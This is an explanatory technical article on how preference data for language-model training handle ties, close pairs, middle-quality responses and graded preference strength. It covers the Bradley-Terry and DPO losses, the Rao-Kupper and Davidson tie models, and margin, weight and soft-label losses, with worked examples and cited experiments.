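# Graded and middle-quality responses in preference data compared with binary chosen-rejected pairs

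## What a chosen-rejected pair records and what it leaves out

Preference data record how people compare responses to the same prompt. Developers of language models use them late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to make the responses people like more probable and the ones they dislike less probable. The data usually consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Many judgments do not fit this format. A person may find two responses equally good or one only slightly better, or may compare five and see a clear best, a clear worst and three in between. A graded comparison is any judgment that gives more information than a forced choice between two responses. Some training methods use graded comparisons directly, but most developers first convert them into pairs, which loses information.

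### From a judgment to a loss

To collect preference data, a developer samples two or more responses to a prompt, the text a user sends to the model. The responses may come from one model or several. The developer then shows them to an annotator, who may be a person or another language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), each dataset entry consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred one. It does not record how sure the annotator was or how much better the preferred response seemed.

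One use of such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each response a number so that preferred responses score higher. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. Training it requires an assumption about how the numbers relate to people's choices, and most developers use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, starts from a hidden strength p for each item, always positive, and puts the chance that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r turns this into

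P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability, and r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap.

Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue. Response A is correct and clear, response B is correct but vague, and response C is muddled. Let their true rewards be 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator has a 0.73 chance of picking A over B and the same chance of picking B over C, because the reward gap is 1 in both pairs. The gap between A and C is 2, which raises the chance of picking A to 0.88, so about 12 annotators in 100 would still choose C.

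To fit the rewards, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

At the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 for a label of A over B, 0.13 for A over C, and 1.31 for the surprising label of B over A. The loss for a single label keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens and never reaches zero, so one label of A over B always pushes them further apart, whether A was slightly better or much better. Only contrary labels stop this. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A and 27 choose B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which is the true value. The size of a gap therefore comes from how often annotators disagree, and a single pair contains no information about it. A dataset with one label per pair can still teach a reward model something about size, but only through similar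 pairs elsewhere in the data.

The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so rewards of 102, 101 and 100 fit the same choices exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0. A preference pair does not record whether either response is good. Lambert points out that the chosen response may be the less incorrect of two wrong answers, and that a model can still learn from such a pair.

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complex and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train the language model on the pairs directly, which they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They start from the usual aim of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. For a given reward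 r, the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of response y and π₀(y) is the reference policy's. The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in any reward gap. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss produces the DPO loss:

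loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]. It measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 between A and B means that the odds of producing A instead of B have grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This change is spread over all the tokens in a response, which can number in the hundreds, so the average change per token can be small.

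DPO also doesn't account for how much better the chosen response is. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the current implicit rewards order the two. At the start of training the model equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight, whether the annotator found the choice difficult or obvious.

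### Three meanings of "middle"

People who complain that pairs ignore the middle may mean responses of middling absolute quality, such as an explanation that is correct but vague. They may instead mean pairs that are too close to call, or responses that rank between others in a particular set.

Two responses can be nearly tied without either being of middling quality. If we add to the example a response A′ that is as clear as A but uses a slightly weaker analogy, with a reward of 1.9, the reward gap between A and A′ is 0.1 and the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is 0.52. The pair is nearly a tie, yet both responses are excellent. Two equally muddled responses would also be nearly tied, but at the bottom of the scale.

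A middle rank is a poor measure of a response's quality because it depends on the other responses in the set. If responses are ranked A, B, C and C is replaced with a response better than A, B becomes the worst of the three even though it is unchanged. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the responses are in quality. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 produce the same ranking as rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the middle response is nearly as good as the best in the first case and halfway between the best and the worst in the second.

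Each meaning requires different data. A rating on an absolute scale can show that a response is middling, a "tie" option can show that a pair is close, and a ranking of three or more can show which response lies between the others. From here on, a "middle response" is one that people judge neither clearly good nor clearly bad among those available for the prompt, so a close pair need not contain one.

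### What each form of graded data loses

Annotation interfaces often collect more information than training uses. Lambert describes a common five-point scale for comparing two responses, with a tie at the midpoint. He also describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Other interfaces collect ratings, which score each response separately, for instance from 1 to 5, or rankings, which put several responses in order. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to "binarize the data along the preference direction", which keeps only the winner and the loser.

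| Form | Example | After reduction to pairs | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | A and A′ are equally good | No pair, or a pair with an arbitrary winner | Evidence that the reward gap is near zero |
| Strength label | A is slightly better than B; A is much better than C | A chosen over B; A chosen over C | The difference between "slightly" and "much" |
| Rating | A scores 5, B scores 3, C scores 1 | A chosen over C | Response B, and the absolute level of A and C |
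| Ranking | A, then B, then C | A chosen over C, or all three possible pairs | Response B, if only the extremes remain |

A ranking loses the least when reduced to pairs, because a developer can keep every pair it implies. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Its annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. In the set of three, keeping every pair means that B appears once as the chosen response and once as the rejected one, so the data still records its middle place. If the developer keeps only A over C, the data doesn't constrain B's reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit that pair exactly as well as rewards of 2, −5 and 0, and the reward the trained model gives B depends on what it learned from other prompts.

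### Preference strength and preference share

A strength label looks like the obvious repair for a pair that omits size, but "size" has two meanings. Preference strength is how much better one person finds one response than the other. Preference share is the fraction of people who prefer one response to the other. Consider two cases:

- Everyone slightly prefers A to B. The share is 100% and the strength is low.
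- Sixty per cent of people strongly prefer A, and the other forty per cent strongly prefer B. The share is 60% and the strength is high on both sides.

Forced choices record the share of annotators who prefer each response, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose every annotator slightly prefers A to B. No finite reward gap minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, so training widens the gap for as long as it runs. If annotators instead care strongly about the difference but split 60/40, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The model thus assigns the larger gap to the difference that annotators care less about. If disagreement came only from annotators' mistakes, share would still track strength, since mistakes are more common when two responses are close. Share becomes a poor guide to strength when people disagree because they want different things.

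The same strength label can measure different quantities, depending on the instructions annotators receive. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators how much more they preferred the chosen response, on four levels (significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better), so the labels measure strength of preference (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, so the label measures the share of people who prefer it. In the unanimous case, an annotator should answer "slightly better" under Meta's instructions and "better" under Liu and colleagues' instructions. In the divided case, Meta's annotators would produce strong labels in both directions, while well-informed annotators following Liu and colleagues would all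 place the pair somewhere between "same" and "slightly better".

Averaging over annotators mixes the two quantities further. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe Nvidia's dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, for which three to five people labelled each pair on six levels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. The dataset records a score of zero as a tie, but that score occurs only when two annotators found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better, so none of them called the pair equal. If three of five annotators strongly favour A and two strongly favour B, the procedure keeps the three and records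 a strong, unanimous preference. If there are only three annotators and they are just as strongly split, two to one, it discards the pair. These rules suit a dataset whose makers regard disagreement as error, and Wang and colleagues do attribute large disagreements to overly subjective tasks or to something the annotators missed.

In the same dataset, a label that marks a pair as "close" may reflect the annotators' training as well as the responses themselves. Labels cluster at "better" in one direction or the other on general, scientific and coding prompts, but around zero on multilingual prompts, whose annotators came from a different company. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may train its staff to give firmer judgments, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

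### How developers have treated close pairs

For Llama 3, Meta's annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response on a four-level scale. Meta used only pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" for both reward model training and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses. It treated the two labels equally. Annotators could also edit the chosen response to improve it, so some prompts had three responses, ranked edited over chosen over rejected.

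The Qwen team at Alibaba also reduced rankings to pairs. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), human annotators ranked several responses to each instruction, but the training set stored only one preferred and one dispreferred response per entry. In a later online stage, the model generated several new responses, a reward model picked the most and least preferred, and DPO trained the model on those two. For the next generation, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team worked mainly on mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. Responses that passed quality checks were labeled chosen and those that failed were labeled rejected, which produced about 150,000 pairs. A binary label suits an answer that is either right or wrong, but it leaves out any comparison between two right answers.

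Reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe the same practice, with a language model in place of the human annotator. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese models, describes using a judge model to score responses from a pool of models and taking chosen responses only from the highest-scoring ones. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes generating four candidates per prompt for a Cantonese model and pairing the best eligible candidate with the lowest-scoring of the other three. The score combined the judge's marks with the length of the response and the language of the model's reasoning.

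The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, gives exact thresholds for keeping a pair. A judge model scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the developers paired the highest with the lowest. They kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the difference was at least 2. Scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3 yield one pair, 9 over 3, and the two middle responses go unused. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 yield no pair because the difference is only 1, although all four responses are good. Scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1 also yield no pair, because the top score is not above 6. The absolute ratings affect which pairs enter training, but DPO receives only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

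For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI went furthest in widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. It took the chosen ones from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, expecting the larger model's answers to be better. On a set of benchmarks where those two models average 83.2 and 35.1, DPO on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 70.3 to 72.9. Training it to imitate only the chosen responses instead lowered the average to 64.5. This is good evidence that the contrast between the two responses carries useful information, but weaker evidence for wide gaps in particular, since the experiment didn't include pairs of more similar quality. Although DPO raised the average, it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

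Close pairs are common enough for these rules to matter. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, used a judge model to score responses from 0 to 9, and paired responses most often differed by 0 or 1. The CantoneseLLM team compared responses that its smaller model wrote under two system prompts, and 25.9% of the comparisons were ties. Pairing the best and worst of four samples makes close pairs less common, since those two usually differ more in quality than two responses drawn at random, but it leaves out the other two samples.

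There is a sound argument for the practice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 48 of every 100 labels on A and A′ would favour the slightly worse response, so a single label on such a pair is close to a coin flip. DPO would still give that label the same initial weight as a label on A and C. Liu and colleagues object that discarding ties wastes samples, and that merging "slightly better" with "better" wastes information annotators have already supplied. A forced choice on a close pair is a poor label, but knowing that the pair is close is still informative, because it can be used to train the model to keep the reward gap small.

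*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's recipe for its small models, replaces the fixed labels of winner and loser with probabilities. During training, the model produces two responses, a separate reward model estimates the probability that each would be preferred, and the loss weights both directions by these probabilities. For A and B, with a probability of 0.73, such a loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1. For A and A′, with a probability of 0.52, it is lowest at a gap of about 0.1, so the close pair stays in the data and keeps the two rewards close. Mistral reports that people preferred the resulting models to those trained offline on a fixed set of pairs, but that comparison does not separate the effect of the softer labels from that of online training as a whole. The probabilities also come from a reward model that was trained on ordinary pairs. They estimate which response would win and do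 not directly measure how strongly anyone preferred it.

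## Pairs judged equal

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent an annotator's judgment that A and A′ are equally good. For a reward gap of d, its two win probabilities are σ(d) and σ(−d). These always add up to one, so a tie has probability zero, even when the two rewards are identical. A single tie in the data would therefore make the loss infinite.

One solution is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, ranked models this way, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The loss for a tied pair is the average of the losses for the two possible winners, and is lowest when the gap is zero. Long before language models, statisticians developed two extensions of Bradley-Terry that give ties their own probability.

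### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. We can picture a Bradley-Terry judge as someone who perceives the reward gap plus a random error, and who chooses A whenever the perceived gap is above zero. Rao and Kupper argued that a judge may fail to notice a small difference, so they added a threshold, α. The judge chooses A if the perceived gap is above α, chooses B if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. With θ = e^α, this gives

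P(A over B) = σ(d − α) = p(A) / (p(A) + θ p(B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α),

where p(A) and p(B) are the strengths e^r(A) and e^r(B). The tie formula is what remains after subtracting both win probabilities from one. At θ = 1 the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

When θ is 3, two responses with equal rewards tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. The rewards of the clear explanation A and the vague explanation B differ by 1, so under the model A wins with probability 0.475, B wins with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.415.

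Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a rule about choices instead of a theory of perception. The rule says that the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B should equal the ratio of their strengths, whether or not the judge may also declare a tie. The Rao-Kupper model breaks it. At a reward gap of 1 the ratio of strengths is 2.72, but 0.475 divided by 0.11 is more than 4. Davidson kept the rule and added that the tie probability should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. If the wins have probabilities k p(A) and k p(B), the tie has probability 2νk √(p(A) p(B)), where ν sets how common ties are. Choosing k so that all three add up to one gives

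P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2ν √(p(A) p(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν √(p(A) p(B)) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2ν √(p(A) p(B))).

Bradley-Terry is the case ν = 0. At ν = 1, equal responses again tie half the time, and the formula describes a judge who makes two independent Bradley-Terry choices, each with half the reward gap, and reports a tie when the two choices differ.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 (win, tie, loss) | Davidson, ν = 1 (win, tie, loss) |
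|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475, 0.415, 0.109 | 0.387, 0.470, 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.711, 0.246, 0.043 | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 0.854, 0.140, 0.006 |

The Davidson and Rao-Kupper models differ most on pairs with a wide gap in quality, where Davidson's still predicts a fair number of ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also describes Davidson's model as gated, meaning that it first determines whether the pair is a tie and, if not, uses ordinary Bradley-Terry to determine the winner. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold affects both whether the pair is a tie and which response wins if it is not.

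### Putting ties into DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both models into DPO, calling the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D. They kept DPO's method of turning a policy into an implicit reward, which does not rely on Bradley-Terry, and replaced only the formula for the labels. The loss is −log P(A over B) for a pair with a winner and −log P(tie) for a tied pair, where d is now the implicit reward gap. They set θ to 3 and ν to 1, assuming that equal responses tie half the time, and did not tune either value.

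For a pair with a winner, DPO-RK and DPO-D both widen the gap, as DPO does. The DPO-RK loss for such a pair is −log σ(d − α), the DPO loss with a fixed margin of log 3, or about 1.1. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero, so each update pushes the gap towards zero, and the push is stronger when the gap is larger. At a gap of 1, the update's weight is 0.37 in DPO-RK, 0.23 in the half-a-win-each loss and 0.12 in DPO-D. Plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training.

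When training begins, all implicit rewards are zero, so a tied pair has no effect under DPO-RK or DPO-D. It affects the model only after updates on other pairs have given its two responses different implicit rewards. If a developer instead picks a winner arbitrarily and uses plain DPO, the tied pair pushes the model towards that winner from the first step.

### Translation and summarization experiments

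For Chinese-to-English translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored each with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. They built a much smaller French-to-English set in the same way. For summarization, they first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on an existing set of human preferences. For each prompt, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap as a tie, which turned about 15% of the data into ties.

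No person judged any of these pairs equal. The two translations out of 32 with the closest BLEURT scores may both be excellent or both be poor, and a reader may see a difference that BLEURT doesn't measure. In the summarization ties, people had named a winner. Chen and colleagues tested these ties by swapping every winner and loser. After the swap, plain DPO produced summaries that beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% before, so the original order seems to have contained little useful information. They note that no substantial preference dataset with human-declared ties existed at the time.

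Plain DPO did worse when trained with the tied pairs than without them at nearly every distance from the reference policy, which supports the usual practice of discarding ties. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with the same ties, roughly matched plain DPO trained on clear pairs only, and often stayed closer to the reference policy. Chen and colleagues measured that distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

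The effect is clearest on Chinese. The starting model had a BLEURT score of 61.6. Plain DPO on clear pairs reached 67.1 at a KL divergence of 29, and with ties added it never passed 66.6. DPO-RK and DPO-D reached 67.1 at divergences of 12 and 13. (One plain DPO run scored 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the human ones.) The comparison may somewhat overstate the new methods' advantage, because plain DPO's divergence fell and its score did not as Chen and colleagues raised the penalty constant β. They stopped at 1.55, so a higher β might have narrowed the gap in divergence.

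On French translation, the gains were negligible. Plain DPO on clear pairs scored 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7, DPO-D scored 76.6 at 10.3, and plain DPO with ties still reached 76.4. At some settings, DPO-RK's translations were more than 50% longer than the human ones, which barely lowered their BLEURT scores. In summarization, DPO-RK beat the human-written summary 68.0% of the time at a divergence of about 12, compared with 63.7% for plain DPO on clear pairs at about 10. The best runs of plain DPO and DPO-D both reached 71.5%. Each of these win rates comes from 256 summaries and one random seed, so a difference of three or four points could be chance, although DPO-RK also led at several smaller divergences.

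Ties hold the model near the reference policy because when people split evenly on two responses, the best-fitting implicit reward gap is zero. The trained model should then produce the two responses in the same proportion as the reference policy did. This condition applied to half of the translation pairs.

Chen and colleagues also used the trained models to classify new translation pairs as wins or ties, by taking whichever outcome had the highest probability. With their settings, the Rao-Kupper formula labels a pair a tie when the gap is below about 0.85, and Davidson's when it is below about 1.39. The test set held 3,980 clear pairs and as many ties, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies at β = 0.1, the best setting:

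| Training | Formula used to classify | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
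| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Leaving close pairs out of the training data does not make a model give their two responses similar rewards. The model trained only on clear pairs missed most of the ties because it gave them large reward gaps. Its gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK. A gap of 13 amounts to near certainty that one translation is better, and the model produced gaps this large, in either direction, for translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores.

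### How many ties to include

Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. They trained two small reward models, one based on Llama with 1 billion parameters and one on Gemma with 2 billion, using the loss that counts a tie as half a win for each response. Their ties were also machine-generated, using a larger reward model that estimated the probability that one response was better. A random draw turned this estimate into a label, with ties more likely the closer the estimate was to 0.5. An estimate of 0.8 became a tie 40% of the time and a win 60% of the time, so many of the ties were pairs with a likely winner.

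| Share of ties | Llama, familiar data | Llama, new data | Gemma, familiar data | Gemma, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

The figures are the share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly. "Familiar" pairs were held out from the training dataset, and "new" ones came from RewardBench, a separate test. Including some ties in training improved accuracy on familiar pairs by up to two points, about as much as some settings varied between runs. Results on new pairs were mixed. Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, but Gemma scored lower with 75% ties than with none. Training on ties alone failed because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

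Ties had a much larger effect on confidence. Liu and colleagues also measured how far each model's predicted probabilities were from those of the larger reward model, using a loss that is 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than always predicting 50%. With a quarter of the pairs tied, it fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Because the labelling procedure never made the lower-scoring response the winner, the data had no contrary labels to stop the gaps from widening, and the ties did this instead.

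### Whether ties need their own parameter

Liu and colleagues object to using the Rao-Kupper model for this purpose. They argue that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, so it doesn't need the probability of a tie the way a football forecast does. The threshold is also an extra value to tune, and by their count a five-level scale would need three such values. Their method gives a tie a soft label of 0.5, handles finer scales the same way and adds no parameters. A proof that finer labels reduce the variance of learning supports this approach.

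As ν shrinks towards zero, Davidson's loss for a tie becomes the loss that counts a tie as half a win for each response, apart from a constant. All of these losses pull the gap between tied responses towards zero, but they differ in how strongly they do so and in how they treat pairs with a winner.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if people judge as the Rao-Kupper model describes, splitting ties evenly and then fitting Bradley-Terry makes every nonzero reward gap too small. When the Rao-Kupper tie parameter θ is 3, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77 and a true gap of 2 as 1.61. This doesn't change which response ranks higher, and because the shrinkage is fairly even over this range, a developer could offset much of it by adjusting β. The error therefore seems unimportant for most uses of a reward model.

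Neither team compared the two approaches on the same data, so the experiments do not show which works better. Chen and colleagues' baseline gave every tie a winner. Their results therefore show that it helps to tell the model when a pair is tied, but not whether a soft label of 0.5 would have worked as well.

### What annotators mean by a tie

All of these losses treat a tie as evidence that the reward gap is near zero. An annotator may have meant something else:

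| Meaning | Example, for the child's question about the sky | What it implies about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Two clear and correct explanations | Both high, with a small gap |
| Both bad | One muddled explanation and one false one | Both low, with an unknown gap |
| Incomparable | One simple but incomplete, one complete but too technical | Better in different ways, which one number cannot express |
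| Undecided | The annotator does not know the physics | Nothing |

Only a judgment that two responses are equal clearly justifies pulling the gap between them to zero. Treating undecided pairs the same way could teach a reward model that correct and incorrect answers are equally good whenever a question is hard to check. Sometimes the two cases can't be separated afterwards because the annotation instructions combine them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt in which a judge model must give the same code, D, whether it finds two outputs equal or cannot decide between them.

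Chatbot Arena separates two meanings of an equal judgment, with one button for a tie and another for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". In their model, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the voter's personal threshold of acceptability, regardless of how much better it is than the other.

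When the same two unchanged models met repeatedly, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, replacing votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed flat. The rise remained when Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each voter's own votes over time and when they controlled for the kind of prompt, so they attribute it to rising standards. Among votes that did name a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share did not change. Some pairs that would once have had a winner were therefore labelled "both are bad", and a developer who merged that label with ties would train the reward model to score the two responses equally.

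Even a sincere tie can depend more on the question than on the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. Ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7% of the Arena votes above, so these draws may well include both. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers skipped those updates, predictions of later results, including draws, improved by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference.

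To see when draws occur, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely for those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two competing models' ratings made little difference. This is a good reason not to infer from a draw that two models are equally capable, but it is a weaker objection to ties in preference data, because a reward model scores individual responses, and two correct answers to an easy question can be equally good.

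### Testing reward models on equal answers

Most tests of reward models check only whether the better response gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds 102 prompts that each have several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score for this set combines two checks. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones, because a reward model should not strongly favour one correct answer over another. If "red" gets 3, "green" gets 2.8 and "pink" gets 0, the model passes both. If "green" gets only 0.5, the model still passes the first check but fails the second, because the spread of 2.5 between the two correct answers exceeds the gap of 0.5 between "green" and "pink".

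Among the 21 highest-ranked models in the 2025 results, scores on ties ranged from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. These scores did not closely follow overall quality. The model with the best average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on ties, lower than several models ranked below it. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on chosen-rejected pairs. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.3 on ties, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.4. A large reward model can therefore learn to treat equal answers alike without tie labels, at least when the answers are short and plainly correct. The set does not include answers that are equally bad or good in different ways.

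The benchmark's tied prompts, like close pairs in training data, are easy to leave out. The other five sets each have one right response and three wrong ones per prompt. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of reward modelling with language-model judges, excludes the tied prompts because they do not fit its evaluation setting.

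## Slightly better and much better: training on preference strength

When annotators call two responses equal, a developer can train the reward gap between them towards zero. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" suggest how wide the gap should be when one response wins. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats both labels as the same win. To use the difference, developers have subtracted a margin from the reward gap, multiplied the loss by a weight, or replaced the definite win with a soft label.

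*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset whose guidelines tell annotators to choose "much better" when, for instance, one answer is correct and the other is not, "better" when one response is clearly ahead but the other is still appropriate, and "slightly better" when the differences are minor or a matter of taste. For the child's question about the sky, an annotator might find the clear explanation A slightly better than the vague B and much better than the muddled C.

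### Margins, weights and soft labels

In these formulas, d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, so the ordinary loss is −log σ(d).

- Margin: −log σ(d − m). Meta introduced this loss in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the model family before Llama 3, with a larger m for stronger labels.
- Weight: −w log σ(d). Wang and colleagues introduced this one and call it the scaled loss. Their w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".
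- Soft label: −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Apple used this version for its own language models, according to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, who give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four levels of strength.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as the estimated probability that one response is preferred over the other. Using 0.95 for "much better" therefore converts a judgment of how much better a response is into an estimate of how often it would be preferred.

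If the reward gap is 1 and the label is "much better", the ordinary loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap raises the loss to −log σ(−2), or 2.13. Multiplying the ordinary loss by a weight of 3 gives 0.94. Using a soft label of 0.95 gives 0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 1.31, or 0.36.

Training depends on the slope of the loss, though, not its height. The next table gives the slope for a pair labelled "much better", expressed as how strongly each loss widens the gap. A negative number means that the loss narrows the gap.

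| Current gap | Ordinary | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight push about equally hard. They differ on pairs that the model gets badly wrong or already gets right. When the model scores the much worse response 3 points higher, a margin adds almost nothing to the ordinary push, while a weight triples it. When the gap is already 3 in the right direction, the margin still pushes at half strength and the weight hardly pushes at all. Wang and colleagues argue that the high margin loss of 2.13 on a correctly ordered pair could lead the model away from a correct prediction. Training on the pair can't do this to the pair itself, since the push always widens its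 gap in the right direction, but it could affect other pairs this way because the model scores them with the same parameters.

Only the soft label has a finite target. Its loss is lowest where σ(d) equals p, which is a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for p = 0.95 and a gap of 1.10 for p = 0.75. The other two losses keep falling as the gap widens, as the ordinary loss does, so a margin of 3 makes the gradient fade later but does not stop the gap from growing past 3.

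Suppose A is rated slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A much better than C, with soft labels of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95. These labels correspond to reward gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.94, which can't all hold because the first two add up to only 2.20. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.25 on each side of B, which puts the middle response halfway between A and C at a definite distance from both. With margins or weights, B also stays between A and C, but both gaps widen for as long as training runs.

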